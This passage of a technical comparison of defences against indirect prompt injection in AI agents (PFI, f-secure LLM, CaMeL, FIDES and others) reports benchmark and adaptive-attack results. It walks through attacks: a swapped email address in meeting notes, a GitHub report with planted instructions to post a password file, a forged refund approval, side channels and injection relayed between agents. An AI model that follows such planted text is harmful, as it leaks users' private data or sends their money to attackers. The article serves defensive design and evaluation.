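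Other current results are less reassuring. *Kairos* (2026), from October, reports attack success rates between 28% and 47% for three undefended agents on AgentDojo. *AttriGuard* (2026) also gives a reason to distrust the low scores, which is that recent models have probably seen the standard attack texts in training. Its indirect evidence is that an off-the-shelf model, simply told to delete planted instructions, did better than most detectors trained for the purpose.

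The gap that Choi and colleagues found between planted instructions and planted data on GPT-5.2 matters more for PFI. Kim and colleagues' results already showed it for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where prompt injection succeeded on 12.37% of AgentDojo tasks and data injection on 38.14%. If models keep getting better at ignoring planted instructions, data injection will make up more of the attacks PFI has to stop, and PFI depends on the user most for stopping those attacks.

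### Attackers who adapt

AgentDojo's attacks are static, meaning they were written before the defence under test existed. A real attacker can keep changing an attack until it works. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models with attacks that adapt in this way. One detector had blocked every static attack on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the adaptive attacks got past it. Of five defences that had kept static attacks near zero on that model, only Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of permissions, also kept adaptive attacks near zero.

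Progent is a system-level defence, meaning one enforced by software around the model. Narisetty and colleagues found few adaptive tests of such defences and ran a small one on Progent. Progent reduced the average success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack succeeded no more often, at 2.6%. They used one small model, eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites and a single handwritten attack, which they admit may have been weak.

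PFI has no comparable result. For planted instructions, this gap matters less than it would for a detector, because rewording a message doesn't help if the trusted agent never receives it. An adaptive attacker would do better to imitate a trusted source or write something a user will approve. Narisetty and colleagues include both attacks in the test protocol they propose.

Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeed far more often when the user tells the agent to do whatever a document says, without naming an action. PFI handles such requests by asking the user whether the trusted agent may read the text, so the user's approval matters most in the riskiest tasks. According to Narisetty and colleagues, Progent's developers simulated a user who approves everything and still measured attack success of about 0.5% to 4.2%. Kim and colleagues report no such test of PFI.

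No independent group appears to have re-tested PFI as of December 2026. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, re-tested the system-level defences CaMeL, Progent and DRIFT using their official code, but did not include PFI. Kim and colleagues' code is public, so a prospective user could repeat the tests with a current model and their own trust list, refusing every alert in one run and approving every alert in another.

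## Choosing between PFI, f-secure LLM, CaMeL and later designs

PFI, f-secure LLM and CaMeL all build on the Dual LLM pattern, in which the model that plans doesn't read untrusted text. They differ in how much that text can still affect the plan, which values it can supply to a tool, and who makes the decision when a value looks doubtful.

| Design | What may shape the plan | What may fill a tool's argument | Who decides in doubtful cases |
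|---|---|---|---|
| f-secure LLM (2024) | The request and trusted results | Any data, trusted or not | Nobody during the task. The user sets trust beforehand. |
| CaMeL (2025) | The request. Tool results can only select among branches already in the plan. | Whatever the tool's policy allows | The policy, which can refer the call to the user |
| PFI (2025) | The request, trusted results, and untrusted text that the user has approved | Any data, with an alert before untrusted data reaches a privileged tool | The user |

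IsolateGPT has a trusted planner that hands tasks to a separate agent for each application, and it asks the user when one application makes an unplanned request to another. Kim and colleagues point out that these agents return their results to the planner, so a planted instruction can still reach it.

### f-secure LLM protects the plan

*System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, 2024) divides the work between a planner, an executor and a security monitor. The planner is a language model that writes one step at a time in a fixed format, naming the tool or model to call and its input. The executor is ordinary code that runs exactly that step. The monitor then passes the trusted parts of the result to the planner and withholds the rest. The planner can still use withheld data in a later step through a reference such as `{Data_output:1}`.

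The monitor filters item by item. In one of the paper's cases, a user asks the agent to read emails about budgets and notify the manager if any budget exceeds $1,000. The search finds two emails from colleagues, with budgets of $724 and $1,024, and one from an attacker. The planner receives only the colleagues' figures and notifies the manager. But if the only large budget were in an honest supplier's email, the filter would hide it from the planner, and the user would get no prompt about it.

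Wu and colleagues prove a property called execution trace non-compromise, where the trace is the sequence of steps the agent takes. If the request and all trusted information stay the same, every possible sequence of steps remains equally likely as before, even if strangers write entirely different emails and web pages. The definition uses probabilities because a language model may plan the same request differently each time. An attacker therefore can't add a step or redirect the plan, however persuasive the planted text is. But steps can contain references to data, and the property doesn't cover that data, which the attacker may still control.

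### CaMeL checks each call

In CaMeL, a privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted version of Python. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted data. An interpreter runs the program, tracks which values came from which others, and tags each value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks these tags, called capabilities, against a security policy (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*).

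CaMeL's programs can contain conditions, which gives it some flexibility that f-secure LLM and PFI lack. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), untrusted data may select among a program's existing branches but can't add new ones. An agent could therefore book a hotel if its reviews are good, without first asking the user to let the planner read the verdict on them. Fake reviews could still trigger the booking, unless a policy stops it. The model also has to write the program before it sees any data, so it can't plan the steps of an installation guide it hasn't read.

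### Sending Bob the document

The CaMeL paper's main example is a request to send Bob the document he asked for at the last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. Suppose the notes count as untrusted, and an attacker has replaced Bob's address in them with their own.

With f-secure LLM, the attacker gets the document. The planner has another model extract the address and passes a reference to it to the email tool. The monitor controls only what returns to the planner, so it does not stop the email. The steps are the same as with notes containing the correct address, and the proved property still holds.

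CaMeL's interpreter records that the address came from the notes. If the policy allows email only to addresses the user already trusts, the attacker's address fails the check and the software can ask the user. A policy can also require that the recipient be allowed to read the document. That would catch an attacker who keeps Bob's address but changes the document's name to that of a salary list. A check on the recipient alone would miss this because Bob's address is genuine.

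This protection depends on the policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies in their experiments, so only the plan was protected. The altered address would then work, as it does against f-secure LLM.

With PFI, the address is a data ID and the email tool is privileged, so PFI alerts the user and shows the address and where it came from. The document's name is also a data ID, so using it to fetch a private file raises another alert. The user can spot the changed address if they already know Bob's, but may miss it if they were relying on the notes.

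If the user has marked the source of the notes as trusted, PFI gives the trusted agent the notes as plain text. The address has no data ID, no alert appears, and the attacker gets the document. Kim and colleagues show the harmless version of this case, in which the agent emails Alice the schedule from a trusted calendar without asking. An attacker who can edit trusted notes can also plant instructions in them, and the trusted agent, which has access to every tool, will read those instructions.

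The planner in f-secure LLM is exposed in the same way. CaMeL's planner doesn't read tool results, even those from trusted sources, so planted instructions can't change its program. But CaMeL could still use the altered address if its policy accepts any address from the notes.

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) ties each approval to one exact request. If anyone changes an email's recipient after approval, the software that sends the email rejects the request. Four of 629 AgentDojo attacks still succeeded, and three of those used permitted actions with a target the attacker had chosen. This check doesn't help if the address was already wrong when the policy approved the request.

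### What CaMeL costs

Narisetty and colleagues give CaMeL's best-known result. With OpenAI's o3 model, it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

Ma and Schmid ran CaMeL's released code and got much lower scores. It completed 29 of 97 tasks without attacks (29.9%) and 195 of 629 under attack (31.0%), and no attack succeeded. The 31.0% is the better figure to compare with the 77%, since both come from runs under attack.

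The model probably explains much of the gap. Ma and Schmid's main experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model than o3, and they presumably used it for CaMeL too. A weak model is more likely to make mistakes when it has to write a whole program in advance. They also needed an adapter to connect CaMeL to their version of the benchmark, which may have caused some tasks to fail.

Ma and colleagues, who built the AutoDojo benchmark, tested CaMeL on five models using its developers' code and policies. They used 57 AgentDojo tasks and left out the office-work suite. Each cell below gives the percentage of tasks completed when there were no attacks, first by the undefended agent and then with CaMeL.

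| Model | All 57 tasks | Slack (21 tasks) | Travel (20 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7 → 26.3 | 76.2 → 28.6 | 65.0 → 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2 → 52.6 | 95.2 → 42.9 | 70.0 → 70.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2 → 28.1 | 81.0 → 23.8 | 60.0 → 25.0 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5 → 38.6 | 95.2 → 19.0 | 80.0 → 60.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2 → 40.4 | 95.2 → 23.8 | 55.0 → 55.0 |

Attacks succeeded at most 1.8% of the time, even when adapted to the defence. The GPT-4o-mini result is close to Ma and Schmid's, which suggests their adapter was not the main problem. A model that does well without a defence won't necessarily do well with CaMeL. For example, DeepSeek-v4-Flash completed the most tasks undefended but lost the most when CaMeL was added.

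The kind of task also seems to matter. In 13 of the 20 travel requests, the user specifies the action and all its details, and two models lost nothing on that suite. Every Slack request leaves some detail for the agent to find in outside content, and all five models lost more than 45 points there. The suites are small, but the pattern fits a design that fixes its plan in advance.

None of these percentages can be ranked against PFI's, which come from a modified AgentDojo and presumably include approvals by the user.

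CaMeL also needs someone to write its policies. Its developers, quoted by Willison, list policy upkeep and user fatigue among its limitations. In *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), Tallam and Miller, who work for a security vendor, add that each tool has its own policy function, so a company with hundreds of tools can end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their tests on the more open-ended AgentDyn benchmark because it would need too many new policies. They note that AgentDyn's developers had recorded zero successful attacks on CaMeL, but also zero completed tasks.

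A narrower check may let an agent complete more tasks. ROPE, a 2026 design by several of AutoDojo's developers, tracks only the origin of sensitive arguments, such as a payee. With GPT-4o-mini, it completed 59.6% of the 57 tasks, more than twice CaMeL's share. However, 4.4% of adaptive attacks succeeded against ROPE, while none succeeded against CaMeL.

### Secrecy needs its own label

PFI and f-secure LLM label data only for integrity (who could have tampered with it), not for confidentiality (who may see it). Integrity labels alone are not enough for data that is both untrusted and private, such as the new doctor's letter.

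FIDES, a Microsoft design, labels content separately for trust and confidentiality. The trust label is either trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label is public, private or, for the most sensitive personal data, "user identity". Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework in May 2026 as an experimental feature. By default, it hides untrusted text from the main model and sends it to a quarantined model, much as PFI does. Developers can turn this off and rely on the labels alone.

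Microsoft's example is an agent that handles bug reports on GitHub. An attacker files a report with instructions to read a file of passwords and post the contents as a public comment. If the main model reads the report and follows them, the framework lets it open the file, but the contents carry a private label and the comment tool accepts only public data, so the framework blocks the comment or asks the user. This check would work even if someone had wrongly marked the report as trusted. PFI would have nothing to flag in that case, because neither the report nor the file would be behind a data ID.

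If a developer forgets to label a tool, FIDES treats its results as trusted and public, whereas PFI treats data of unknown origin as untrusted. In FIDES, once untrusted text enters the main model's context, the rest of the run also counts as untrusted unless the developer removes that text. Its confidentiality levels are also too coarse for the Bob example, because a limit on the email tool could block or allow private documents but couldn't allow them only for Bob. CaMeL can do this with its lists of permitted readers.

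CaMeL can also keep private data from the company that hosts the planner. Willison notes that the planner never receives tool results, so the quarantined model could run on the user's computer while the planner runs in the cloud. PFI's trusted agent, by contrast, reads trusted results directly, including private files.

Labels don't stop every leak. Tallam and Miller describe a program that reads a secret number and requests a web page that many times. Anyone who can count the requests learns the number, even though the program never sends it. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's developers demonstrated such side channels against their own system.

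A single trusted label also can't specify which actions a person is trusted to take. A colleague might be authorised to change a meeting room but not to send the user's documents. A stricter rule would allow an action only if everyone who influenced it is authorised to take it. Whoever altered Bob's address would then need authorisation to send the document, so the email would not go out. But the rule would also block an email that quotes a stranger's web page, even if the user wants to send it.

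### The objection from context

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that separating data from instructions is not enough. Attackers can manipulate an agent by giving it false context, as in the refund email that claims to have the department head's approval. Strict separation also blocks legitimate uses, because people often want an agent to follow instructions in a document or act on a colleague's email.

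PFI deals with the second problem better than f-secure LLM or CaMeL, because its trusted agent can read and follow an installation guide if the user approves.

PFI's defense against false context is weaker. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay all approved refunds, and a refund request from an untrusted address claims that the department head approved it. The trusted agent might ask an untrusted agent whether the refund is approved. The trusted agent has to read the answer to act on it, so PFI alerts the user. But the alert may show little more than the word "true" and the sender's address. It doesn't show whether the department head really approved the refund, and the user may not even see the claim.

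The alert gives the user a chance to phone the department head, which a fixed rule can't do. If the user judges only by how convincing the message looks, they have no better basis for deciding than the detectors that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested. A useful alert would include the original claim and, where possible, a link to the approval record. PFI shows no alert when the request comes from a colleague whose address the user trusts, even if the colleague has invented the approval.

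### Which design for which task

f-secure LLM suits tasks where untrusted text only needs to be summarised or passed on, and where a false summary would do little harm. Its security checks take about a ten-thousandth of the time the model needs to write a step, and it doesn't interrupt the user. It is a poor choice if outside data supplies a recipient, a payment amount or a shell command.

CaMeL is the better choice for repeated tasks with a predictable structure, such as booking travel within set limits or sending documents to known clients. The developer can write the policies once and reuse them, and the agent can run unattended if the policies block doubtful calls. Results vary so much that anyone considering CaMeL should first test it with their own model and tasks.

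PFI suits a personal assistant whose user is present and knows enough to judge the alerts. Its main advantage is in tasks where the agent must follow a document that nobody could plan for. If the assistant handles a lot of private data, a developer should add confidentiality labels or use FIDES, provided they label every tool and can accept experimental software.

Systems whose agents call other agents need extra care. Peters-Gill and colleagues built one from three CaMeL agents and planted an instruction in a database. The first two agents treated it as data, but the second included it in a request to the third. The third agent read the request as the user's words and emailed private data to the attacker. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately and preserves the data's labels. PFI has a similar gap if its trusted agent passes a data ID to another agent,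 because PFI replaces the ID with the stored text before the call. The user might see an alert, but if they approve the call, the other agent could read untrusted text as a trusted request.

None of these designs suits an unattended agent that must carry out whatever tasks are on an outside to-do list. f-secure LLM and CaMeL can't build a plan from the list, and PFI needs someone to read and approve the list first. A company that wants this kind of automation would do better to limit who can edit the list and which actions the agent can take.
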